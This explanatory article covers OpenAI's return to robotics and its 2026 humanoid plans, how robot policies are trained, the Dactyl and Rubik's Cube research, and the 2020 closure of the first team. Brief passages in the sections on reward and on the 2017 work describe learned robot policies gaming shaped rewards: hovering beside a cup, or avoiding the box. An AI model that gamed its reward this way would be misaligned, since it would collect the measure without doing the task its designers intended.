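# OpenAI's return to robotics and its hiring of robotics engineers

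## What OpenAI announced, and how a robot learns

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has twice had a robotics team. The first taught a robot hand to handle objects, and OpenAI wound it down in 2020. The company rebuilt a team in 2024, and in the late summer of 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would build a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, with two arms and usually two legs. He expected a demonstration in 2027. On 13 November 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dissolved the second team as a separate unit and moved its staff into larger groups. OpenAI confirmed the move and said it would speed up the robotics work. Shao still gave 2027 as Altman's target for a first public showing.

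### Altman's statements and their dates

The earliest of the 2026 statements appeared in TIME magazine on 26 August, in the journalist Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Heath reported that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots, according to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*. Altman also told Heath that everyone should eventually have a personal robot. OpenAI had already used that idea to recruit engineers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*.

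Altman then repeated the plan on Heath's podcast, Sources. Sources' *Trailer* for the launch episode gave the release date as Tuesday 1 September. A Chinese news item, IT之家's *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人* (2026), dates the appearance to 2 September, probably because of the time difference. humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* reports that when asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers, Altman answered "Both" and added, "We will definitely do a humanoid." He also said OpenAI would make other form factors. A form factor is the overall shape and type of a robot's body, such as a fixed arm, a wheeled machine or a humanoid.

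Altman's widely repeated sentence, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", comes from second-hand reports. bdnews24.com's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) took it from India Today, and names both the podcast and Fortune as places where Altman spoke without saying which one the sentence came from. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) links the announcement to Fortune. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, interviewed Altman in San Francisco on 11 September, and Fortune published the conversation the next day. Her accompanying article, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), covers the dangers of AI and OpenAI's stock market listing but does not mention robots. The year is more certain than the exact wording, because Fortune's own reporter repeated it in November.

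Most readers first heard of the robot in October. Engadget ran Parvez's *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (2026) on 17 October, the Qatar News Agency followed on the 19th, and bdnews24.com on the 20th. Ubergizmo used the word "announcing" in its headline, but OpenAI had announced nothing new. The podcast was by then more than six weeks old and the Fortune interview five. In Israel, *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (גינזבורג, 2026) reported a first prototype in 2027, where Altman had spoken of a demo. Promising a demo is different, because a company can stage one with a single arm on a bench or with a machine it never develops further.

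In the same remarks, Altman said he thought humanoids were unlikely to become a common sight on the streets for several more years. Earlier in 2026, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that he expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's breakthrough with the public in two to three years, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

OpenAI has not disclosed most of what a buyer or a competitor would want to know. Humanoid.guide, citing Forbes, says the missing details include a prototype, a delivery schedule, a production target, a manufacturing partner and who would do the final assembly. The Qatari agency's report, printed in Gulf Times as *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026), adds the final design, the technical specifications and what the robot will be able to do in the demonstration. Neither account gives a price. Mossalgue calls the plan a statement of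 intent, which seems right.

### The two arguments for the plan

Altman favors a human shape because "the world is very much designed for people," and so "matching that form factor seems good." Doors, keyboards, tools and cars are made for bodies of a certain height and hands of a certain size, so a robot with the same proportions could in principle work among them without changes to the room. IT之家 reports that OpenAI would design something else where a human form brings no practical advantage, such as in data centers. The argument justifies arms and hands better than legs, since a wheeled base can bring two hands to a keyboard, though it cannot climb stairs.

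The other argument is about which part of a robot is hardest to build. Altman declined to describe the robot's body and told the interviewer that it mattered less than "figuring out the brain that makes the robot work", meaning the AI models that turn camera and sensor data into movement. Robot manufacturers have reason to disagree. Koetsier's *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the Optimus humanoid, describing it as "the hardest product to scale manufacturing". Tesla began producing Optimus units roughly five years after announcing the program, and it missed its target of about 10,000 for 2025. OpenAI is itself advertising for engineers of motors and gears, which suggests that it doesn't expect the body to be easy either.

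Altman and Musk are partly talking about different problems. Musk is talking about making many thousands of identical robots from parts that few suppliers make, while Altman is talking about getting even one robot to do useful work in an unfamiliar room. A demonstration in 2027 requires solving only Altman's problem, but a personal robot for everyone requires solving both.

### Picking up a cup

A single action is the easiest way to see what the "brain" has to do. A robot stands at a table with a cup on it, and someone asks the robot to pick up the cup.

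Cameras deliver images of the table, perhaps thirty a second. Sensors in each joint measure its angle, and sensors in the fingers measure pressure. Software gathers these readings into one long list of numbers, the observation, written *o*. The policy, which in current robots is usually a trained neural network, takes in the observation and computes an action *a*:

*a* = π(*o*)

Here π is the policy. The action is another list of numbers, such as the angle each joint in the arm and hand should reach a fraction of a second later.

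A simpler and much faster program then turns those target angles into force. A common rule is

torque = *k*₁ × (target angle − present angle) − *k*₂ × (present speed)

The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second slows it to keep it from overshooting. The actuator, usually a motor with gears, sensors and cooling, produces the torque that moves the joint.

After the arm moves a few millimeters, the cameras deliver a new image, the policy computes a new action, and the cycle repeats. Over several seconds, the hand approaches the cup, the fingers open and touch its sides, and the pressure readings rise. As the cup leaves the table, the fingers take its weight. If the cup starts to slide, the next observation changes, and a good policy tightens the grip. Nobody has to write code telling the robot when to close its hand, because the network's calculations determine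 the timing. The problem of robot learning is to find a network whose calculations produce the right timing.

Many designs divide the work. Mossalgue gives the example of Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure presented in February 2025. It separates slower processing of images and language from faster motor control. This makes sense for the cup, because the robot needs a large network to work out which of five objects on the table is "the cup", and a half-second delay at that stage does no harm. If the cup starts to slip, the robot has to react faster than that.

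### Reward, demonstration and simulation

There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning the robot tries, and a numerical reward marks success. An engineer might award one point if the cup is ten centimeters above the table after ten seconds and nothing otherwise. Training then adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below one, so that earlier success counts for more. The difficulty is that an untrained arm flails, almost never lifts a cup, and so almost never earns the point from which it could learn. Engineers can add small rewards along the way, say for bringing the hand closer. But then the policy may settle on holding the hand beside the cup and collecting those rewards indefinitely.

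Reinforcement learning also takes an enormous number of attempts. A million ten-second tries would keep one real robot busy for 116 days nonstop, not counting time lost when its fingers or the objects it handles break. A thousand simulated robots running in parallel at ordinary speed would finish in under three hours. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) explains that OpenAI's first team turned to simulation to save time and hardware.

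A policy trained in simulation can perform worse on a real robot, a loss that engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. If two fingers hold a cup of mass *m* from opposite sides, friction has to carry the weight, so each finger must press with a force *N* of at least *mg* / 2μ, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and μ measures how well the fingertip grips the surface. For a 300-gram cup and a μ of 0.6, that comes to about 2.5 newtons. A policy trained in a simulator with that value may well learn to press with 3 newtons, which works every time there. If the real cup is wet and μ is 0.3, each finger needs to press with 4.9 newtons, so the cup drops. The gap also arises because motors respond late, rubber fingertips deform and light falls differently on a real table. Gulf Times still counts the gap among the major challenges for robotics.

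One remedy is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's physics and appearance at random during training. If the friction coefficient μ ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, a fixed squeeze of three newtons fails in many of the trials. The policy can either always squeeze with more than seven newtons or adjust its grip at signs of slipping. If some of the cups are fragile, only adjusting works. OpenAI varied friction, the object's mass and the conditions of the hand's own movement when it trained its robot hand, Dactyl.

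The other way to train a policy is imitation learning, which needs no reward. People show the robot what to do, a computer records each observation and the action the person chose, and training adjusts the network until its actions closely match the recorded ones. The demonstrations already show how to lift the cup, so the robot doesn't have to discover it through random trial and error. But small mistakes can compound. If the hand drifts two centimeters to the left of any demonstrated path, the policy has no example to follow, its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors accumulate. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. It therefore helps to record people recovering from mistakes as well as clean successes.

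The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, for example with a second pair of arms or hand-held controllers. The advantage is that the data is recorded through the robot's own cameras, joints and grip. The drawback is the labor, since an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Figure reported about 500 hours of teleoperated behavior for Helix. At ten seconds each, that would be enough time to demonstrate lifting a cup 180,000 times, but a household contains many other kinds of objects.

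### Why there is no internet of robot data

Language models had no such bottleneck. In pretraining, a company trains a large model on a broad mass of existing data before adapting it to particular tasks, and for language that data was available in the text people had already put online. Text is also convenient for training because the next word, which the model has to predict, is already on the page.

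The robot equivalent of the next word is the next motor command, which hardly anyone has had a reason to record. Online video doesn't supply this data. A video of someone lifting a cup shows where the hand went, but not how hard it pressed or which joints a robot with different arms should have turned. According to humanoid.guide, a useful record covers what a robot attempted, how hard it gripped and what moved as a result. Even that data transfers imperfectly to a robot with longer arms or fewer fingers.

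OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later cited the shortage of robot data as one reason for closing the company's first robotics team. The other was that OpenAI saw a quicker route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. Koetsier sees the same shortage as the reason for OpenAI to build its own robots, which would produce the missing data. Mossalgue is rightly more cautious. Owning the hardware would let OpenAI choose what to record and test each new model on the same machine, but it is uncertain whether this would lead to better robots, and there is no public evidence that a fleet is already gathering such data.

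During 2026 OpenAI came to think that it might need less robot data than it had expected. A spokesperson told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, which must capture something of how objects move to generate realistic video. Since then, the spokesperson said, they had found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra worked on robots directly. In October the chipmaker Nvidia published a comparison on RoboLab-120, a simulated test of handling objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of cases, compared with 51% for specialized robot policies. According to 宋, GPT-6 Astra needed a set-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach 74.8%; with direct generation it scored 66.3%, still well above the specialized policies.

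This is a striking result for a model nobody built as a robot policy, and it supports Altman's view that the brain is what to work on. But the result comes from a simulator and has yet to be reproduced on real hardware. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, objects that a very large model runs in a distant data center, so every command must make a round trip over a network. That delay matters when the cup slips free, because it falls about five centimeters in a tenth of a second. O’Shei would leave planning to the large model and keep the fast control loop on the robot, much as Helix separates the two. O’Shei also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who points out that robotics companies working on factory floors collect physical data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce.

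## The robot hand, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's first robotics team did almost all of its training in simulation. Its best-known result came in October 2019, when a five-fingered robot hand turned the faces of a scrambled Rubik's Cube until it was solved. Most of the work behind that result was on the gap between simulation and reality, particularly how varied a simulator has to be for a policy trained in it to control a real hand.

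### Groundwork in 2017

The team began with vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table and found that it needed no photographs in training. They used crude simulated images, with random colors, gradients and checkerboards covering the table, the robot and the objects. They also varied the lighting and camera position between images and added up to ten irrelevant objects. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes varied enough, a real table would look like one more variation.

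On webcam images of a real table, the network was off by about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. That was close enough for a one-armed Fetch robot, moved by conventional planning software, to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. When Tobin and colleagues left the irrelevant objects out of the training images, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters.

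Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a network from demonstrations instead. Ordinary imitation learning produces a policy for one task. They made the policy choose an action *a* from both the current observation *o* and a demonstration *d*, written *a* = π(*o*, *d*), so a single network could carry out whichever block-stacking task the demonstration showed. In training, they gave the network one full demonstration and had it predict the actions in a second demonstration of the same task.

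After training on 140 block layouts, the policy could build 43 it had not seen before. It almost always succeeded when only a few blocks needed moving, but less often on longer tasks. "One-shot" describes only the new layouts, because the policy had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations of each of the 140 old ones. A hand-written program produced all of those demonstrations, and even that program often failed on the hardest layouts.

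Reinforcement learning was hard to apply to robot arms because an untrained arm almost never earns a reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from failed attempts. Suppose the goal is to put a box at point A, and the arm leaves it at point B. The attempt earns no reward, but the same movements would have succeeded if B had been the goal. The training program therefore stores the attempt twice, once with A as the goal and once with B. In a toy problem where the policy had to set a row of switches to a given pattern, a standard algorithm could handle at most 13 switches, but it handled 50 with hindsight replay.

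The same team tried giving small rewards for bringing the box closer to its target, but none of the versions they tested worked. In some runs the simulated arm learned not to touch the box, because clumsy contact lowered its reward. With hindsight replay and a plain success-or-failure reward, the arm learned to pick up the box and place it in mid-air. On a real Fetch arm, that policy succeeded in two of five trials, because it had trained on exact box positions and the camera's estimates were slightly off. After retraining with random position errors of about a centimeter, it succeeded in all five.

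The hand project that followed used no demonstrations. Its learning method needed fresh attempts from the current policy, so it could not replay old ones with new goals. The main technique it kept from 2017 was random variation, which it extended from the look of a scene to its physics.

### Dactyl and the block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave Dactyl the task of turning a block over in its palm. They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial product on sale since 2005, which has five fingers and 24 joints. Twenty motors move the joints by pulling on 40 tendons. Few people had adopted the hand because controlling so many joints at once was difficult.

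In each trial, an experimenter laid the block on the palm and a computer set a target orientation. Once the hand had turned the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the computer set a new target. The score was the number of targets reached in a row. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

Sixteen tracking cameras located small lights on the fingertips. Either those cameras or three ordinary ones located the block. The hand also had touch sensors, but the team did not use them for Dactyl. Each sensor measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip. That pressure also changes with the temperature and the weather, and nobody could simulate it convincingly.

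Every 80 milliseconds the policy took in the fingertip positions, the block's position and the rotation still needed. It then chose one of 11 possible changes of angle for each of 20 joint commands, and a faster controller turned these into motor force by a spring-like rule of the kind described earlier. The reward at each step was

*r* = *d*(before) − *d*(after)

where *d* is the angle left between the block and its target. Reaching the target earned 5 extra points and dropping the block cost 20. For a block that starts a quarter-turn away (1.57 radians), the small rewards add up to about 1.2 by the time it is close enough, and the bonus brings the total to 6.2. One drop cancels more than three such successes. The formula also avoids the trap of a policy that collects small rewards indefinitely, because holding the block still earns nothing and turning it back loses what it had gained.

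### Training on random physics

The simulator was a rough copy of the hand. It applied force directly to the joints, where the real hand has tendons, and modeled the rubber fingertips as rigid. The team first fitted 264 of the simulator's values to a recording of the real hand's movements, then randomized around them. At the start of each attempt, the program randomly scaled the masses of the block and each part of the hand to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their standard values, friction to between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and joint damping to between 0.3 and 3 times. It also varied the block's size by up to 5%. Gravity varied slightly in strength and direction.

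If λ stands for one complete draw of these settings and *P* for the distribution they come from, training looked for the policy π with the highest

*J*(π) = E[ *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … ], with λ drawn from *P*

E is the average over both the draws of λ and the chance events within an attempt. A policy that works perfectly in one version of the simulator but drops the block in all the others gets a low average. The team set γ to 0.998, so a reward that arrives 28 seconds later still counts half as much as an immediate one.

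Other disturbances imitated effects that the simulator did not model. Each motor had a 50 percent chance of responding one step late for a whole attempt. Fingertip markers disappeared for a second at a time, as they sometimes did in the laboratory, and small random forces pushed the block.

Most of these settings stay fixed during an attempt, so the first few seconds of handling provide information about the rest. To use this information, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the policy a memory, an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. The researchers did not specify what the memory should store, but from its contents after five seconds they could predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, policies with memory reached a median of 13 targets, compared with about 3 for policies without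 it, although the team ran those tests at different times on a robot that changed with each repair.

OpenAI trained the hand's control network, called the policy, with proximal policy optimization (PPO). After each batch of attempts, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It limits the benefit of changing any one probability by more than about 20% in a single round, which keeps a lucky batch from ruining the policy. A second network provides the expected result by predicting the total reward still to come. This network was used only in training, so it could use exact values from the simulator, such as the block's speed, that the real set-up could not measure reliably.

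OpenAI had already built software to run PPO on a large scale for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. For Dactyl, 384 machines with 16 processor cores each ran the simulations, and one machine with eight graphics processors updated the networks. Together they generated about two years of simulated practice per hour. Training in the fully randomized simulator took around 100 years of practice, or 50 hours of real time. Almost all of that computing went into coping with variation, since the policy reached the same level of skill without randomization in three simulated years, or an hour and a half.

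A separate vision network used images from the three ordinary cameras to estimate the block's position and orientation, and the policy received these estimates instead of the images. The team trained this network on a million simulated states, with random lighting, colors, materials and camera positions. Its errors averaged 2.7 degrees and 3.1 millimeters on simulated images, and 5.0 degrees and 9.3 millimeters on real ones. The estimates from real images were still accurate enough for the policy to turn the block.

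### Results on the real hand

To find out which kinds of randomization mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies, four of them with something left out, and gave each ten trials on the real hand. They alternated between the policies so that wear on the robot would affect them all alike. These are the numbers of targets reached in a row:

| Training | Median | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
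| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| No random physics | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| No delays, slack or other unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

Ten trials is a small number, but a difference between 13 and 0 is hard to attribute to luck. Randomization did not close the gap between simulation and reality, since the fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Its ten real trials also varied widely, from one target to the full 50. With the ordinary cameras locating the block, the median was 11.5, close to the 13 with laboratory tracking.

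The hand's hardware also limited its performance. The most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down, and when the team locked that joint, the median number of successful rotations in a row rose to 28.5. Blocks also caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. The hand kept breaking, and repairs often changed how it behaved. With an octagonal prism the median was 5, even after extra training on that shape, and with a ball the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Still, specialists had not expected a policy trained in simulation to get this far. "I was kind of amazed," the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*.

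### Ranges that widen themselves

A year later the team ran the unchanged 2018 policy on the hand again, and the median number of targets it reached fell from 13 to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) attributes the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulation. A new policy trained with the old randomization ranges did no better, with a median of 1. The researchers had spent months in 2018 manually adjusting those ranges to suit the robot, and they no longer fitted it.

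Their solution, automatic domain randomization (ADR), starts with no variation and adds more as the policy improves. Each simulator setting λ has a range with a lower edge φᴸ and an upper edge φᴴ, and both edges start at the same calibrated value. In about half of the attempts, the program picks one setting, fixes it at one of its edges and draws the others at random from their current ranges. It then counts how many goals the policy reaches. Once it has 240 counts for that edge, it averages them. An average of 20 or more moves the edge outward by 0.02, and an average of 10 or less moves it back by 0.02. Anything in between leaves the edge where it is.

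Take the size of the cube. The simulator computes it as

size = 57 mm × exp(0.15 λ)

At λ = 0 the cube measures 57 millimeters, like an ordinary Rubik's Cube, and training starts with only this size. When the policy passes the test at the upper edge, φᴴ rises to 0.02 and cubes of up to 57.2 millimeters appear. Suppose φᴴ later reaches 0.50, so the largest cube measures 61.4 millimeters. If the policy then averages 23 goals with cubes of that size, the limit rises to 61.6 millimeters. If it averages 14, the limit stays the same and training continues. If it averages 8, the limit falls to 61.3 millimeters.

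By the end of training, the simulated cube's size ranged from 49 to 66 millimeters. Reaching that range took about 50 outward steps in each direction, and so at least roughly 12,000 test attempts at each end of the range for this one setting. Real cubes are unlikely to vary that much, but a policy that has to handle all of those sizes cannot memorize one set of finger movements and must adjust its grip to the cube in the hand. The researchers expected that this ability to adjust would also help with differences between simulator and reality that nobody had thought of.

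ADR can vary only what someone has modeled in the simulator. To imitate other effects, the team used untrained networks with random weights to disturb the hand's commands and push the cube. This worked better than using a network trained to make the hand fail, apparently because the random networks produced more varied disturbances.

The fairest test of ADR compared two policies trained on the block for the same two weeks with the same computing power. The policy with manually set ranges reached a median of 1 target on the real hand, and the ADR policy reached 11.5. The two performed about equally well in simulation, so ADR's advantage was in transferring to the real hand. Much longer training with ADR raised the median to 42. Policies trained with ADR also learned faster than those trained on wide ranges from the start, because ADR began with an easy version of the task.

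### The Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because it has moving parts. Akkaya and colleagues modeled it as 26 small pieces with 66 possible directions of movement. A sloppy turn can jam the cube because a misaligned face blocks the faces next to it. The team calibrated the model only roughly and relied on ADR for the rest.

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy received them one at a time as subgoals. Each subgoal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face came to the top. The hand never had to turn a side face, because turning the top face had proved far easier.

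The system also had to measure how far each face had turned. A single picture of a standard cube does not show this, because a center sticker looks the same after every quarter-turn. For most experiments the team used a modified Giiker cube, a commercial product with sensors inside that report the face angles by Bluetooth. For the others they cut a corner off each center sticker so that the vision network could read the angles. In both cases the cameras tracked the position of the cube and the laboratory system tracked the fingertips.

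Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each. It added up to about 13,000 years of simulated practice, 130 times as much as for the block.

For the measured trials, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it by a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips. Scrambling a cube is as hard for the fingers as solving it, and it saved the staff from setting up a scrambled cube correctly every time. A half scramble meant 22 of the 43 subgoals. Each policy had ten trials:

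| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean subgoals | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The hand controlled the cube better than its 20% success rate suggests. The best policy's ten trials ended after 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 subgoals. The maximum was 50, and the full scramble took 43, so one trial stopped a single step short. In total the hand completed 268 subgoals and failed 8, a failure rate of about 3% per subgoal. If failures were independent, it would complete 43 subgoals in a row 28% of the time (0.971⁴³ ≈ 0.28) and 22 in a row 52% of the time, which is close to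 the two and six trials out of ten that did so. The hand was far less reliable than long tasks require. To finish the full sequence nine times in ten, it would have had to fail only about once in 400 subgoals. The sequence was also a severe test, because it required 26 quarter-turns, the most that any position of the cube needs, and nearly all positions need fewer.

The hand was also slow. The best policy took about 12 seconds to turn a face and 6 to 7 seconds to flip the cube, so a full scramble would take about seven minutes.

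The team then disturbed the hand while it worked, in ways that had not been part of its training. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but the researchers did not count successes and failures, so the size of the effect on its performance is unknown.

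The researchers measured adaptation properly only in simulation, over 10,000 trials. Once the policy had settled in, flips took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory mid-trial, the time per flip jumped, then fell. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then declined, though performance never fully recovered. Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning, meaning that during training the policy learned how to learn about a new environment while operating in it. The evidence for this is good. From the policy's memory alone, they could tell with over 80% accuracy whether the simulated cube was larger than average. Their guesses about the cube's weight, which matters less when turning a face, were at most slightly better than chance.

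Eighteen people signed the paper and described it as the work of the whole robotics team. Its list of contributions credits Arthur Petron and Jonas Schneider with building the physical robot set-up. Most of the others worked on learning, vision, simulation and software. Outside companies supplied the hand, the fingertip tracking and the electronics for the sensor cube. Hardware still took a good deal of effort. A larger pulley in the wrist made its tendon last more than three times as long, and new tensioners extended the life of the finger tendons five to ten times. Without such repairs and improvements, it would have been hard to get ten comparable trials in a row.

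### The argument over "solving"

OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), opens by claiming that the company had trained two neural networks to solve the cube. One network controlled the fingers and the other interpreted the camera images, but neither chose the moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, responded with seven criticisms. Exxact, a company that sells computers for AI work, counted three that made this same point in different words. It sided with OpenAI, pointing out that both the paper and the announcement prominently mention the solver that chose the moves, and that another group had used similar language about a smaller, simulated cube.

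OpenAI had already answered the objection in the paper, where it wrote that the key problem was sensing and control and that existing software easily finds the moves. That is a fair description of the research, and a learned solver would not have made the project more interesting as robotics.

At the launch, Peter Welinder, who helped lead the team, contrasted the hand with the many robots that solve the puzzle very fast but are "very purpose-built," as quoted in De Maesschalck (2019), *One-handed OpenAI robot solves Rubik's Cube*. The hand could in principle pick up anything, but the policy controlling it had been trained for months on a Rubik's Cube and could do nothing else. De Maesschalck nevertheless told readers that the robot "was not specifically built or trained" for the cube, and that it had used reinforcement learning to reach the goal of solving it. Misunderstandings like this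 one support Marcus's complaint about the presentation, even though OpenAI had disclosed the facts.

The sensors inside the cube are a more serious objection. The best policy completed the full scramble in two out of ten trials with them, and in none with cameras. A robot in a kitchen would have to pick up things that have no Bluetooth sensors in them. Akkaya and colleagues described the sensor cube as a stepping stone and said that they eventually wanted to use vision alone with an unmodified cube, which they believed possible. They had tried a vision network with memory, but found it very hard to train and ran out of time.

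Critics also objected that most attempts failed. The paper gives the result of every trial, so OpenAI did not hide this either, but a video of one successful run leaves a different impression. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov try to separate the progress from the publicity. They note how "slickly produced" OpenAI's video was and how much the company emphasized robustness. Nobody had measured how robust the real hand was to disturbances.

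The comparison on the block, which used equal training time and computing power, is strong evidence that wider, automatically chosen variation in the simulator made a policy work far better on a real hand. That is a narrower claim than the one in the headline. It remained unclear how well the method would work for other objects, because each new object still needed its own training, and training for the cube had taken months.

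Other researchers adopted the hand as a standard problem. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which presents a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors, reproduces OpenAI's hand experiments with domain randomization and the same kinds of observations. By then OpenAI had closed its robotics team. By 2026 a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, could handle many kinds of objects, at least in the simulated RoboLab-120 test.

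## Why OpenAI closed the robotics team in 2020

OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the Rubik's Cube result. It made no announcement. The news came out the following June, when Wojciech Zaremba, the cofounder who had led the team, mentioned it in a podcast interview.

### Why sources give two different years

Zaremba was talking to Lukas Biewald, who hosts a podcast for Weights & Biases, a maker of software for AI developers. In the episode *What Could Make AI Conscious?* (Biewald, 2021), released on 3 June 2021, Biewald asked why Zaremba had chosen to work on robotics. According to Weights & Biases' transcript, Zaremba replied that OpenAI had changed its focus "as of recently" and that he had disbanded the team.

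In mid-July the technology news site VentureBeat reported the remark. An OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "Last October we decided not to pursue further robotics research," and said the company had moved the team to other projects.

Several reporters then mistook the date of the disclosure for the date of the closure. On 20 July 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported that OpenAI had "recently" disbanded the team. *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group* (Oitzman, 2024) dates the shutdown to July 2021. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) gives 2021 in its first sentence and 2020 in its third. In September 2026 humanoid.guide was still repeating 2021, which it took from Forbes, while The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* gives October 2020, the better date because it comes from OpenAI.

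### Zaremba's data argument

Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, gave a shortage of data as the main reason. The team had generated 13,000 years of simulated practice, but all of it was with one cube. In August 2021, on the *Wojciech Zaremba* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the missing data as gigabytes of first-person recordings of robots solving many different problems.

He told Biewald that when the team started, its members had thought they could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning." Their most ambitious attempt at this appeared in January 2021, three months after the decision to close. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table, and they automated both inventing the tasks and practicing them.

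The robotics team used two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and the arrangement it leaves becomes the goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and tries to reach that goal. Bob earns 1 point for each object it puts in place and 5 more once all of them are there, while Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails. As Bob improves, Alice can earn those points only by setting harder goals. Every goal is possible, because Alice has just reached it. When Bob fails, the training program gives it Alice's movements to imitate, so human operators don't have to provide demonstrations.

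The resulting single policy could set a table, stack blocks and solve simple puzzles without having trained on any of those tasks. This was a clear advance on the hand, which needed new training for each object. But Plappert and colleagues tested the policy only in simulation, and Alice could make goals using only the objects and physics built into the simulator.

By then Zaremba had seen what pretraining could do for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He now believed that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could come afterward. He offered no calculation for the factor of 100, so he probably just meant "far cheaper".

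He still believed in the team's approach to robotics. He told Biewald he thought the work would have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. But OpenAI's aim was AGI, and he thought robotics lacked some of the components needed for that.

Data was only one of several obstacles. Zaremba expected robots to need a model that could process video as well as GPT-3 processed text, but video requires much more computing power. An uncompressed color image of 300 by 300 pixels takes 270 kilobytes, about as much as 45,000 words of English, and a model has to process several such images to detect any movement. A model that could do this well would probably be very large and therefore hard to run in real time.

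The team knew from experience how much speed mattered. Zaremba told Fridman that one colleague's model had been much better than the others at solving the cube, and for a while nobody knew why. The model was no different, but he was running it from a laptop with a faster processor, so its commands reached the hand sooner. Zaremba preferred to work in fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had more than that.

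### Human feedback, money and the move to code

The spokesperson gave VentureBeat a different reason, saying OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning with human feedback led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This makes reinforcement learning possible for tasks such as writing a good summary, where nobody can write down a formula for success. The explanation fits OpenAI's later use of the method to train ChatGPT.

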